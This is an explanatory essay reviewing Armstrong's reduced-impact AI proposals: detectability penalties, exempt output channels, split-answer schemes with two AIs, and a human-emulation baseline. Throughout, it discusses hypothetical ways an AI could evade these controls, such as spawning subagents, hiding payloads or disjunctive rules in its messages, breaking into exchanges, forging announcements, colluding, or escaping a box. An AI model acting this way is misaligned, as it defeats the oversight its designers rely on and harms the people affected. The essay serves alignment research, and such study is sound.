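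An AI can also change its estimates honestly, by learning more. As Arbital explains, an AI in training may have a simple model in which most actions affect only a few things, and the penalty may work well. The AI may later learn that every action slightly affects everything within reach. If the penalty counts the things affected, every action then receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which action the AI chooses. The detectability test is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses probabilities, but it still depends on the AI keeping a correct concept of X as its model of physics improves.

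Armstrong conceded in the discussion of *Reduced impact AI* that the method fails if the AI misidentifies X. One commenter imagined the AI aiming the moon laser at the wire beyond the gas, so that it switched itself on again without the signal passing through the gas. The restarted AI might conclude that a penalty about X did not apply to it. Armstrong answered that this sounded like anthropic reasoning, which he had banned. The ban addresses that conclusion but doesn't prevent the restart. Normally the first AI would have to count any damage the restarted AI does as its own impact, but here the damage follows from the laser coordinates, which are exempt.

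A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* thought that an outsider who learned the value of X could also blackmail the AI, and that convincing the AI that they might know X would be enough. The outsider would presumably threaten to publish the value, since a newspaper report that the AI had run would make the future easy to distinguish from ¬X. Armstrong's sealed box makes this harder, but the people who build the box might still learn the value.

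### Subagents and accumulating effects

Subagents, which are agents that an AI creates to act on its behalf, are a serious problem for penalties that restrict what the AI itself can do. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation, discourages an AI from changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Naiff and Goel report a later result of Armstrong's, that an AI can get around a limit on increasing its own abilities by creating a subagent that gains power for it. Persuading a human to act for it could have the same effect.

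They point out that this matters much less for a measure based on the state of the world, such as the comparison of many unrelated variables. It also matters much less for the detectability test, since a subagent's factories leave as many traces as factories the AI runs itself, so in this respect Armstrong's design is stronger than some of its successors.

The advantage disappears if the AI is working from a false assumption. Armstrong's 2015 post *High impact from low impact* proposes that two AIs each supply half of an answer while assuming that the other is off. Armstrong admits that one of them could create a subagent that behaves well if the other AI is off and "completely crazily" if it is on. The AI that created the subagent would still pass the test, because the test covers only the imaginary case in which the other AI is off.

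Small effects can also add up. Suppose each AI is allowed to raise the expected ratio to 1.01, enough to move every record in the slice of a million from 0.50 to 0.50005. A thousand AIs pushing in the same direction would move the records to 0.55. Detectability grows roughly with the square of the shift, so their combined expected ratio would have more than 4,300 digits, even though each AI passed its own test. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had considered committing to a million different experiments so that no single run would attract much attention.

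Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the other AIs exist and to what they produce. This should stop the AIs from dividing a harmful plan between them. It seems less useful against AIs that have the same goal, because they can push the world the same way without coordinating. Armstrong and Levinstein call the proposal a patch, and warn that people tend to stop patching when they run out of objections, which may be before the design is safe.

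### Later doubts about impact penalties

Some later critics thought that even a working penalty would not help much. Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, collected their arguments in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. He began with Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's research but doubted that impact measures would lead to much progress on the central problems of alignment. Turner then spent five minutes listing reasons a sensible critic might agree. Safety measures take time and computing power, so competition encourages developers to drop them. If many groups can build powerful AI and none can align it, the first group to set its penalty too low, or remove it, could cause the catastrophe the others had avoided.

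Turner's list also includes an objection from Christiano, who expected AI to accelerate change until people no longer understood what was happening. People would then want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AIs. These are all large effects, so it is unclear what "low impact" would mean for an AI with such a job. Christiano thought low impact made sense if people had the technology to transform the world, had agreed not to use it, and mainly worried about doing so by accident, but he considered that situation unlikely.

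Naiff and Goel are more hopeful and call low impact a promising path, at least in the medium term. But they deny that physics alone can define it. They take an example from Armstrong's later work, in which an AI calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. They conclude that an AI has to learn from people which changes matter.

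That gives up some of the simplicity that made reduced impact attractive, but Naiff and Goel argue that learning what people consider important should still be easier than learning what they consider good. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact action. Where people disagree, an AI could treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. This might make the AI less useful, but it would err on the side of caution.

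## Exempting the message from the test, and other ways to get useful work

If a reduced-impact AI gave the right coordinates for the moon laser, the Earth would survive the comet, which would be strong evidence that the AI had run. Before he thought of the human reference, Armstrong tried several ways of allowing such an answer while blocking everything else a powerful AI might do.

### A message the examiner already knows

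In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong's solution is to give P, the idealised examiner, the AI's message as well as the background knowledge B. If the message is O, the likelihood ratio becomes:

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, O, B)

P is now conditioned on the laser having the right coordinates in both worlds, so it assigns a high probability to the planet surviving in both. A ratio close to 1 means the slice contains no further evidence of the AI. If the AI had also escaped and covered the Earth in factories, the coordinates would not explain the factories, and the ratio would be large.

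The rules of probability show exactly what the exemption removes. The combined evidence from the message and the slice is the product of two ratios:

[P(O | X, B) / P(O | ¬X, B)] × [P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, O, B)]

The left-hand ratio measures how strong the message is as evidence that the AI ran. The right-hand ratio measures how much evidence the slice adds to that, and Armstrong penalises only this addition.

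This requires the same message to have some chance of appearing in the ¬X-world, since a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Armstrong therefore imagines that if the starting signal fails, the output wire is connected to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce a message. The message will almost always be nonsense, but if the coordinates take 40 binary digits, the gas would produce the right ones about once in a trillion attempts. That is enough, because P is only used to estimate what would follow if this happened.

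Daniel Dewey, another researcher, noticed a problem with this. If the signal failed and perfect coordinates arrived anyway, it would be more likely that something else, such as a passing cosmic ray, had started the AI than that the gas had typed them. P would reflect this, so the baseline would no longer be a world without the AI.

Suppose a cosmic ray has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting the AI after a failed signal. That is about 1,100 times the chance that the gas produces the right 40 digits, so P would assign a 99.9% probability to the AI running in the ¬X-world too. If an AI started by a cosmic ray would behave like any other, the ratio could never exceed about 1.001, and the AI could take over the planet with almost no penalty.

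Armstrong's solution is to replace O in the lower half of the ratio with Õ, which stands for the same message but specifies that the gas produced it:

P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)

He thinks this is feasible because the AI already needs to understand physical events such as X. But Armstrong and Levinstein use plain O on both sides in their later paper, so Dewey's problem applies to their formula as printed.

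Longer messages may cause trouble even with Õ. A commenter calculated that the gas would type a particular 100-byte message about once in 10²⁴¹ attempts. Aliens manipulating the gas as a prank, or the AI being in a simulation, is more likely than that. Õ does not clearly exclude these explanations, since the gas would still have typed the message. The AI might then use a very strange world as its baseline, perhaps one in which nothing exists beyond its immediate surroundings, so destroying the rest of the world would not matter.

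The commenter suggested specifying that nothing had manipulated the gas, but did not know how to formalise this. A simpler remedy was to ask for one binary digit at a time, because the gas would get each digit right half the time and a correct digit would not be surprising. Another commenter warned that AIs answering separate parts of a question could collude, which would make their answers as dangerous as one long message.

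### What the exemption leaves open

Armstrong described the result as an AI with "no back channels for action" rather than a true reduced-impact AI, because the message itself can still do harm. One commenter pointed out that the AI could aim the laser to only shrink the comet and divert it towards a city. Armstrong didn't see how this would help an AI whose goal was to save all humans. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the goal being safe. The penalty would not stop an AI that had some other reason to destroy the city.

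Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the channel narrow. A commenter wanted to allow only the bits needed for the coordinates, so that the AI could not hide extra information in the signal. But some questions need long answers, and the same commenter doubted that any length would be safe for an answer explaining how to build and aim the moon laser with only a year left before the comet arrived. Nobody in the discussion knew how short a message had to be to prevent an AI from using it to escape.

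Another critic asked why this was better than an ordinary box with one outlet. Armstrong admitted there was little difference so far between his design and a really good box. But an ordinary box can leak through sound or electromagnetic waves, and a more intelligent AI would be better at finding the leaks. The advantage of a reduced-impact AI is that it has a reason not to use them, though this doesn't make the outlet itself any safer.

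Armstrong also considered applying a smaller penalty to effects that pass through the channel, instead of exempting them. Some work might not need the channel. If a constant stream of paperclips flowed through the AI's room and nobody counted them carefully, the AI could add a few and nobody would be able to tell 50 years later.

### Two AIs with half an answer each

By April 2015, Armstrong thought a special output channel "feels like cheating". *High impact from low impact* avoids one by dividing the job between two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob. The threat is now an asteroid. Event X switches on Alice, which calculates the laser's x-coordinate, and event Y switches on Bob, which calculates the y-coordinate. Both events are almost certain, but Alice's goals cover only worlds in which Bob is off (¬Y), and Bob's cover only worlds in which Alice is off (¬X).

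If Bob is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so sending the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Alice can therefore send it and get the reward for being right. Bob does the same with the y-coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid. Unlike the exempt channel, this arrangement still penalises Alice for hiding something dangerous in its message, if the danger would also exist with Bob off.

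Alice does not need to hold any false beliefs. *Utility vs Probability* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that changing an AI's utilities can have the same effect on its choices as changing its probabilities. Suppose that sending the coordinate is worth g₁ to Alice if Bob is on and g₀ if Bob is off. Its expected value is:

P(Y) × g₁ + P(¬Y) × g₀

Doubling every utility in the ¬Y-worlds has the same effect on Alice's choices as doubling the odds of ¬Y. Multiplying every utility in the Y-worlds by zero removes those worlds from Alice's expected-utility calculation, so Alice acts as if Bob were certainly off, even though Alice knows that Bob is almost certainly on.

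For example, suppose a correct coordinate earns 1, saving the planet incurs a penalty of 100, and the chance that Bob is off is one in a million. Sending the coordinate is then worth about −99, so Alice stays silent. With the Y-worlds multiplied by zero, sending it is worth 0.000001, which is more than the zero Alice gets for silence.

This works only if Alice cannot affect whether Bob starts. Otherwise, Alice has a reason to cut Bob's wire, because every world with Bob on is now worth zero and a world with Bob off can be worth 1. Armstrong suggests adding a constant to the Y-worlds so that Alice expects the same utility in both cases. However, the right constant depends on Alice's probability estimates, and the two expected utilities may become unequal again when Alice learns something new.

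Most questions don't come in two halves, but the designers can split even a yes-or-no question between Alice and Bob. They pair it with a second yes-or-no question that people can't answer, that doesn't matter, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Alice reports whether the two questions have the same answer, and Bob answers the second question. Each report is useless alone, but together they give the answer to the first question.

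Commenters found several problems with the asteroid version. One said that Alice must assign some probability to people finding the right y-coordinate another way. This is a strong objection, because engineers facing an asteroid would keep looking for a solution if one AI failed to start. If they had a 1% chance of finding the y-coordinate themselves, Alice's message would have a 1% chance of saving the planet. The expected penalty in the example above would then be 1, which cancels the whole reward.

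Another commenter asked why the coordinates were necessary if designers could already make an AI act on a false assumption. Armstrong replied that "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact on the world" is hard to define. Reduced impact seemed easier to define, and a false belief easier still, so he wanted to combine the two.

A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that in the only worlds Alice cares about, the asteroid hits the Earth and destroys the evidence of much that happened before. A commenter imagined the AI starting a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, taking money only from people who would not want it back before the impact. They would never miss the money in the ¬Y-world, but in the real world the asteroid is deflected and they lose their savings. Sealing Alice in a box makes this plan harder, but the baseline is still a ruined planet, where even serious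 harm might make little difference.

In a comment on *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, Armstrong's 2017 post sharing the paper he wrote with Levinstein, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether even the coordinates were safe. With a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, designers could build a safe oracle (a system that only answers questions) to solve the mathematics. Without such a model, the AI would have to work out the physics, and the "correct" x-coordinate might affect the world in unintended ways. A reply under the same post pointed out that the asteroid was only an example of how two uncoordinated AIs could keep their impact low. But Kosoy's point applies beyond the example, because people cannot fully model many of the problems for which they would want a superintelligent AI.

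### When the two AIs can see each other

Alice and Bob can do their calculations in sealed rooms without finding out whether the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that the scheme fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around. Once Alice has seen Bob at work, the only worlds it still cares about are those in which Bob is off and something else, such as an elaborate hoax, explains what it saw. Nobody can predict how Alice would behave then, but it would probably not just aim the laser.

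*The president didn't die* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates how strange the behaviour could become. It describes an AI that behaves well if the US president dies on 1 April, and asks how to make it behave well if the president lives. An AI that simply assumed the president had died would have to believe in a conspiracy to hide the death. Each time it failed to uncover the conspiracy, it would conclude that the conspiracy was larger, and with strong enough evidence that the president was alive, it would begin to doubt the laws of physics.

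Dewey suggested letting the AI learn normally and changing this one fact in its models just before it made a prediction. Armstrong tests both designs on a case in which the vice president is a warmonger and the president's death would have led to a nuclear war that destroyed Paris. In the real, undamaged Paris, the AI that assumed the death would think someone had put up fake buildings to hide the crater. Dewey's version would act as if it were in the crater. If it saw an intact army barracks, it would start digging there to find out whether any of the barracks had survived.

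### Extending low impact to the real world

Armstrong and Levinstein's next idea is for Alice to work out what low impact means when Bob is off, then apply the same concepts when Bob is on. Alice might arrive at rules such as "don't take over the world" and program them into a robot, which could then meet Bob's robot and physically aim the laser.

One difficulty is that saving the planet has a large impact, so the robot might conclude that it should miss. The designers could deal with this by making the penalty conditional on the asteroid's deflection. A more serious difficulty is that Alice could give the robot this rule:

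If Bob is off, do nothing. If Bob is on, start a nuclear war.

The rule has no impact when Bob is off, which is the only case Alice's penalty covers. It is a disjunctive concept, one that joins unrelated cases with an "if".

Forbidding the robot to refer to Bob would not be enough. *The president didn't die* explains that an AI can instead use something closely connected with the forbidden fact, such as news reports. Even if the designers allow it to consider only a list of other facts, it can build a second AI that checks the forbidden one. An item on the list could also have a misleading definition, such as "nuclear war if the president dies and peace if not".

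A dangerous rule may not look artificial. Suppose the vice president is a warmonger, so that a coup might prevent a war if the president dies. The AI could adopt the rule "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president" or the rule "launch a coup on 2 April". Both rules lead to the same action if the president has died, but only the first is safe if the president is alive.

*Green emeralds, grue diamonds* (Armstrong, 2015) connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Armstrong's version, an object is "grue" if it is green at certain times and blue at all others, and "bleen" if it is blue at those times and green at all others. These concepts seem artificial because their definitions need an "if". But someone who started with grue and bleen would also need an "if" to define green, since a green object is grue at those times and bleen at all others.

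Armstrong concludes that whether a concept is natural depends on the world and the evidence available there. On Earth, people can easily learn an object's colour without knowing the time, but they rarely learn that it is currently grue without knowing both its colour and the time. He imagines a planet with green suns that are always visible and a blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there would regularly change from green to blue, and the inhabitants would find it natural to have one word for this change.

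*Grue, bleen and natural categories* (Armstrong, 2015) turns this idea into a measurement. To check whether a concept Z is natural relative to Y, one calculates:

[P(Y and Z) × P(¬Y and ¬Z)] / [P(Y and ¬Z) × P(¬Y and Z)]

Z is natural if this number stays about the same whatever evidence arrives. (Armstrong measures the variance of its logarithm.) Suppose that Y and nuclear war are independent and each has a 50% chance. The number is then 1 whether Z is "nuclear war" or "either nuclear war or Y, but not both". Then a report raises the chance of war to 90% without giving any information about Y. The number stays at 1 for the first Z but drops to 1/81 for the second, which shows that the second concept is unnatural.

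Armstrong was less sure of a further condition, meant to catch concepts that are natural in most cases but have an unnatural one mixed in. He also warned that a powerful AI could change which concepts were natural. If it hid everything in boxes, smashed the clocks and set up detectors for bleen, people would find it easier to tell whether something was currently bleen than whether it was blue.

*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (July 2015) applied the measurement to the laser. The robot's goals could refer only to natural facts whose probability changed by no more than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI was on. Seeing the other robot would fail this test, so the robot would have no reason to change its behaviour when they met. An asteroid strike would pass if aiming the laser correctly made the strike only about ten times less likely.

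The discussion under the post showed that a factor of 100 was far too high for something like nuclear war, since it would let a one-in-a-thousand chance rise to one in ten. One suggested fix lowered the limit to 2 and exempted the asteroid's deflection, which brought back the kind of exemption Armstrong had hoped to avoid. He had posted the idea unsure whether it was sound, and conceded in the comments that it might have a "fatal flaw".

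### Restrictions that an AI's behaviour should not reveal

Armstrong had already tried a different way of detecting a hidden "if". *Restrictions that are hard to hack* (Armstrong, 2015) begins with a child who knows that a parent will check on them only once, at midnight. The child can play quietly all evening, or make as much noise as they like until 23:59, stay silent for two minutes and start again. A listener could tell from the second behaviour, but not the first, that something important happened at midnight.

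Armstrong applies this to an AI that designs a second AI that must satisfy some restriction. The second AI must not break the restriction. Its goal, the information it receives and its expected success must also stay much the same if the designers remove the restriction or change it slightly. A hypothetical smarter AI that examined the goal and the information should find it very hard to work out the restriction. The robot that starts a war only when Bob is on would probably fail this last condition, because its program would reveal that Bob mattered.

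The test does not catch plans that are harmful under any restriction. Suppose the task is to cure cancer, and the restriction is that nobody complains about the AI's plans for 100 years. Killing everyone satisfies the restriction without giving any clue to what it is. Armstrong suggested requiring human hearts to keep beating, since there are far fewer ways to kill everyone that meet this condition without revealing it. But he realised that an AI might keep lobotomised bodies alive.

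He later added a counterexample in which every paperclip must contain gold. An AI could hide this restriction by aiming for paperclips of a certain commercial value, which would make gold the best material. It could also require manufacturers to leave their iron unpurified, so that each paperclip contained a few atoms of gold. Both approaches seem to pass the test, but they would lead to very different behaviour, so passing it does not show that an AI will do what its designers meant.

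A commenter thought the method was no better than telling an AI to satisfy an unknown requirement drawn from a range of possible ones. Armstrong disputed part of this, but added that the approach now seemed "very wobbly" to him and that he no longer saw much potential in it.

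## A human or brain emulation as the alternative source of the message

By the summer of 2015, Armstrong had found several ways to get useful work from an AI despite the impact penalty, but each had a serious weakness. An exempt message could still be dangerous, and the scheme with two AIs failed if one could see the other. He considered the new approach in *The AI, the best human advisor* the most interesting so far. It keeps the detectability test but changes what happens inside the box if the AI stays off.

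### Two possible writers in one box

The AI shares its box with a whole brain emulation, which writes the message if the AI doesn't. The AI turns itself off after sending its message, and the designers then scramble the box's contents so that nobody can tell from them which of the two wrote the message.

The noisy gas would almost never have typed a coherent message, so receiving one was overwhelming evidence that the AI had run. An emulation of a competent person will almost always write something coherent, so a coherent message is about equally likely under X and ¬X and is hardly evidence of whether the AI ran. Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* that the emulation only has to make it credible that something other than the AI wrote the message, and that simpler substitutes can sometimes do this.

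A human volunteer could replace the emulation, but a volunteer who wrote the message would know that the AI hadn't written it. Armstrong therefore wanted a volunteer who was willing to die or take amnesia pills at the end of the experiment. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest someone who is about to die anyway, or who has sworn eternal silence. Designers can erase an emulation along with everything else in the box, though anyone who regards it as a person will object to that too.

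The emulation also helps with the problem of failed starts, because the engineers get a message either way and have no obvious sign that they need to try again. Poor advice might still make them suspicious, since they expected a superintelligence, but the final version of the penalty compares only worlds where the advice worked.

### Perfect imitation

The content of a message can still reveal its source. If the message is a working design for a fusion reactor and the emulated person was a dentist, P will conclude that the AI wrote it.

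The AI cannot avoid this just by choosing something ordinary. If the emulation would recommend shares 50% of the time, bonds 30% and gold 20%, an AI that always recommended gold would have an expected likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. Always recommending shares, the emulation's most frequent choice, would still give a ratio of 2. The minimum is 1, which the AI reaches by recommending each investment exactly as often as the emulation would. The same applies to phrasing, spelling mistakes and any other feature of the text that people might preserve for 50 years.

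Under a strict penalty, then, the AI does best by imitating the emulation perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the emulation. If the emulation's advice makes people rich once in a thousand attempts, the AI's advice will do so at the same rate, however much more the AI knows about markets.

Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* gets useful work from imitation in a different way. An AI, Arthur, tries to pass for a human, Hugh, while a second AI, Eva, tries to tell them apart. Hugh has to complete the task every time while making his work look as much like Arthur's as possible, so Arthur has only successes to imitate. This works only if both can do the task by the same method. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Armstrong wanted help with tasks at which the human would nearly always fail, so he needed another way to pick out the successes.

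### Conditioning on success

In Armstrong's example, the users want investment advice that will earn them ten million dollars within a year. The emulation gets three weeks of subjective time to think. To fit this into the one hour he allowed in his earlier box, it would have to run about 500 times faster than a human brain. He assumes that the emulation's advice has a 0.1% chance of earning the users that much, and that the AI's advice would almost certainly do so.

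Success is then strong evidence that the AI was the writer. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the users wait a year and, if the advice has multiplied their fortune by ten, announce that "the AI's advice was good". They would say this even if the emulation had written it, because they can't tell the difference. With A for the announcement and Armstrong's figures for the chances, the likelihood ratio is:

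P(A | X, B) / P(A | ¬X, B) ≈ 1 / 0.001 = 1,000

Someone who started with even odds would now be 99.9% sure that the AI had run. A strict penalty would therefore stop the AI from giving advice that worked, even if the advice sounded entirely human.

Armstrong's solution is to ask how much evidence of the AI remains once P already knows that the users got rich. The designers leave out the factor of 1,000 that comes from success itself and base the penalty only on what the slice adds:

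P(S | X, A, B) / P(S | ¬X, A, B)

This is the formula for exempting the message, with A in place of O, but it exempts much less. Conditioning on O fixes the full text of the message, so nothing in the text can count as evidence of the AI, whereas conditioning on A fixes only the fact that the advice worked. A page of computer code that no investor would have written therefore still counts as evidence of the AI, and so does anything the AI does outside the message. For example, if the AI recommended an ordinary company and then broke into the stock exchange's computers to raise the price, traces of the break-in would be much more likely under X than in a world where the emulation had simply been lucky.

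The formula covers only worlds in which the users make the announcement. If the AI escaped, made them rich and prevented them from announcing it, the ratio would be undefined or meaningless. Designers could fix this by conditioning on whether an announcement was made. An AI whose advice failed would then have to leave behind the same kind of world as an emulation whose advice failed.

### Which messages the AI should send

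The new penalty is lowest when the AI's successful messages have the same distribution as the emulation's successful messages. Bayes' rule gives this distribution. For any message m:

P(m | A, ¬X) = P(m | ¬X) × P(A | m) / P(A | ¬X)

The right-hand side contains the chance that the emulation writes m, the chance that m leads to success, and the emulation's overall success rate, which is 0.001 here. The formula assumes that a message is equally likely to work whoever wrote it. Messages that never work get a probability of zero, and messages that always work become 1,000 times as likely as before.

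The AI should therefore behave as if it had run the emulation repeatedly and sent the first message that would succeed. At a success rate of 0.1%, this would take a thousand runs on average, or about 58 years of the emulation's thinking. An AI that understood the emulation well enough could get the same result without running it.

The table applies the formula to four kinds of message, using invented probabilities. The hidden payload could be disguised computer code that would start a takeover of the world. The last three kinds of message always make the users rich.

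| Message | Chance that the emulation writes it | Share of successful messages |
|---|---|---|
| Useless advice | 0.999 | 0 |
| A lucky, sound tip | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| A tip that pays by crashing the market | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| A tip with a hidden payload | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ |

The bottom row shows why Armstrong thought the method promising. A superintelligence might find the payload easy to write, but a person would almost never write it, and conditioning on success multiplies that chance by only 1,000. An AI that matched the last column would send the payload one time in a billion. An AI that always sent it would have an expected ratio of a billion, because success doesn't explain why the message contains the code.

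The emulation would suggest the market crash once in 10,000 runs, but the AI would send it one time in ten. A commenter on *The AI, the best human advisor* objected that even an adviser who would never take over the universe might recommend something that caused a crash or a civil war while the users profited. The commenter added that asking for a success less likely than 0.1% would improve the advice but also raise the risk of an unwanted outcome. The table supports the objection. Conditioning removes the human's failures, but it can't distinguish good successes from bad ones, so it makes both more common by the same factor.

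In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that conditions on success by resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI, which they call a "probability pump", works similarly, but its options come from a person instead of from everything that physics allows. Yudkowsky remarks that blowing up the building wouldn't even occur to a human rescuer. The human reference helps here because the emulation already has ordinary human values, so nobody has to write them down. It gives much less protection against bad ideas that do occur to people, such as crashing a market.

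Armstrong himself requires less of the AI than matching the last column. He says that it only has to find a message that would make the users rich and that the emulation had at least a 0.01% chance of writing. The market crash just meets this condition, so the AI could recommend it every time. Its expected ratio would then be 1/0.1, or 10, so it would go undetected under Armstrong and Levinstein's threshold, which requires a ratio above 10.

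A strict penalty weight would do better. With μ at 100, no plan with an expected ratio above 1.01 can beat staying silent and letting the emulation write. This limit keeps the crash tip between about 7% and 13% of the AI's messages. It would also allow the payload to appear in up to about three messages in a million, which is still rare but 3,000 times as often as in the table. An AI that could already make the users rich with a sound tip would have little reason to send the payload that often.

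### The announcement as evidence and as a goal

The announcement is convenient because it is easy to define: certain people say certain words by a certain date. What the users want is harder to define. They want to be richer without having been robbed, deceived or otherwise ruined. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that A is only loosely connected with this, and warn that telling an AI to make A happen would be very dangerous.

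Such an AI could threaten the users, send them false bank statements, or write advice whose real purpose is to persuade them that they have succeeded. According to *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), most AIs that can only answer questions would still be motivated to gain control over the world by manipulating people through their answers.

A is much safer as a condition than as a goal, because the penalty uses it to pick out successes in a world without the AI. In that world, a false announcement would need an ordinary cause, such as fraud or a bank's mistake. If false announcements occurred once in 100,000 cases and genuine successes once in 1,000, about 1% of announcements would be false. An AI that tried to leave a similar world behind would also cause false announcements about 1% of the time. An AI with A as its goal would have no reason to keep to that rate. If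 forging the announcement was easier than making money, it might forge it every time.

The task function u should therefore reward the money, not the announcement. If the designers used A for both, the AI would have a reason to forge A, and only the penalty would deter it.

### The probability floor

Armstrong adds that the method should be used only for events with a probability above about 1 in 10,000, because below that "odd events start happening". Conditioning on a very unlikely success mainly selects worlds in which something strange has happened.

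Suppose that under ¬X there is a one-in-a-million chance of success through some strange event, such as a cosmic ray starting the AI anyway or a hacker replacing the message. If the emulation succeeds once in 1,000 runs, these cases make up 0.1% of all successes. At Armstrong's floor, they make up 1%. If the task is so hard that the emulation succeeds once in a billion runs, they make up 99.9%. The AI would then be comparing its own world with one in which a second AI or a hacker had probably acted, so it could do a great deal of harm without standing out.

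Long messages caused the same problem for the noisy gas in *Reduced impact AI*, because a prank by aliens was a more likely explanation for them than chance. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has a similar limit. If its owner asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

The floor can't apply to the exact text of a message. If the emulation made 14 free choices between two equally good words, each version of its advice would have a probability of 1 in 16,384, below the floor of 1 in 10,000. It makes more sense to apply the floor to success as a whole, as Armstrong and Levinstein do when they ask that P(A | ¬X) not be too low. The AI can then offer advice as good as the human's best attempt in 10,000.

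A floor on success doesn't make the smallest number in the table more reliable. Nobody could justify claiming that a person has exactly a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a dangerous payload. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. They suspect that even this is optimistic. One estimate they cite implies that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all the journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

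With the same allowance for error, the chance that the emulation writes the payload rises from one in a trillion to about one in a million, and the payload's share of successful messages rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The AI would still act on its own estimate, which might be better, but the designers shouldn't be much more confident than this based on one argument.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the uncertainty. Armstrong gives several reasons for trusting the emulation: it is a copy of a sensible person, the designers can tell it to avoid anything extreme, and three weeks is too short for its thinking to drift far. When a commenter warned against giving an emulation too much computing time, he replied that this was why he had chosen three weeks. However, these reasons are not fully independent, since a copy that turned out not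 to be sensible might also ignore its instructions.

### Why the goal must be modest

A goal can be too ambitious even if it meets the minimum probability. Armstrong warns that the greater the goal's impact, the more freedom the AI has to hide its own impact inside it. If the users gain ten million dollars without an AI, the world looks much as it did before. But a government about to invade its neighbour might have an even chance of victory without an AI, and if the designers conditioned on victory, they would exempt the effects of a war from the limit on the AI's impact.

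Raising the target can also change the methods that lead to success. If the users ask for ten billion dollars instead of ten million, a sound tip might be enough only once in a million runs, while a tip that crashes the market might still work once in 100,000. Crashes would then make up 91% of the successes. The floor would rule out this request, since the emulation would succeed only about once in 90,000 runs, but the same shift could happen on a smaller scale above the floor.

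The same target may be modest for one user and enormous for another. Armstrong and Levinstein's example of multiplying a fortune by ten is harmless enough for someone with $10,000, but a fund that owned a tenth of the stock market would have to end up with the equivalent of all of it.

These limits also affect the most ambitious use commenters had in mind. One of them liked the idea because it would make the AI no more powerful than "a very lucky and intelligent human", and hoped this would be enough to solve a hard technical problem or even find a better approach to safe AI. But if the emulation had only a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem in three weeks, that chance would be far below the floor. Giving the emulation several years would improve its chances but would remove one of the reasons for trusting it.

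### Whose probability?

Armstrong's calculation uses a 0.1% chance that the emulation will succeed, but it is not obvious whose estimate this should be. The designers and the AI each have one, and the idealised reasoner P would have a third, which the AI can only guess at. Armstrong thought that the scheme should work if they all agreed on how likely the users were to get rich with and without the emulation's advice, but wrote that "there might be problems" if they disagreed.

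Some disagreements are harmless. If P assigned the emulation a 1% chance of success instead of 0.1%, success would favor the AI by about 100 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. Conditioning on A removes this evidence in either case, because every probability in the calculation comes from P.

A disagreement about the relative chances of different successful messages is more serious. The designers may believe the emulation would write the payload once in a trillion runs. The AI may think P would give a figure of once in 100,000, either because it understands human minds better or because it has made a mistake. The payload would then make up about 1% of the successful messages by the AI's estimate, and the AI could send it that often without any penalty. The designers would have no warning, since their table would still show one in a billion.

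P's computing power creates another difficulty. An emulation is a computer program, which normally gives the same output if it starts in the same state with the same inputs. If B included the emulation's code and starting state, P could run it and compute exactly what it would write. The designers' 0.1% only reflects their ignorance, and under P only one message would be possible. If that message was bad advice, the users could get rich under ¬X only through one of the odd events that the floor is supposed to exclude. To avoid this, the designers would have to feed random noise into the emulation and keep B too imprecise for P to predict the noise.

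The estimates will also change as the AI learns. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent uses the same imperfect model of the world to calculate both the baseline and its own departure from it. An error about the emulation would therefore distort the standard by which the AI judges its messages. They compare a change in the model to a loss of religious faith, after which private blasphemy no longer seems to matter. An AI that revised its theory of human psychology might likewise change its estimate of which messages a human could have written, even though the emulation had not changed.

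Armstrong suggested that a more complex method might account for the different estimates directly, and said he would return to the question. His paper with Levinstein does not offer such a method.

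## Chatbots, set answers and human judges in place of the emulation

Armstrong dropped the emulation three months after proposing it. Any other credible writer in the box would do, so nobody had to wait for brain emulation to be invented.

Waiting for a human brain emulation would have taken a long time. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) write in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that neuroscientists can image brain tissue in extreme detail but cannot yet turn the images into models that behave like the tissue, because the data needed to learn how do not exist. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers in a new Stanford project plan to train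 a model of the human brain on five years of data that have yet to be collected, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) mentions doubts about the project's feasibility.

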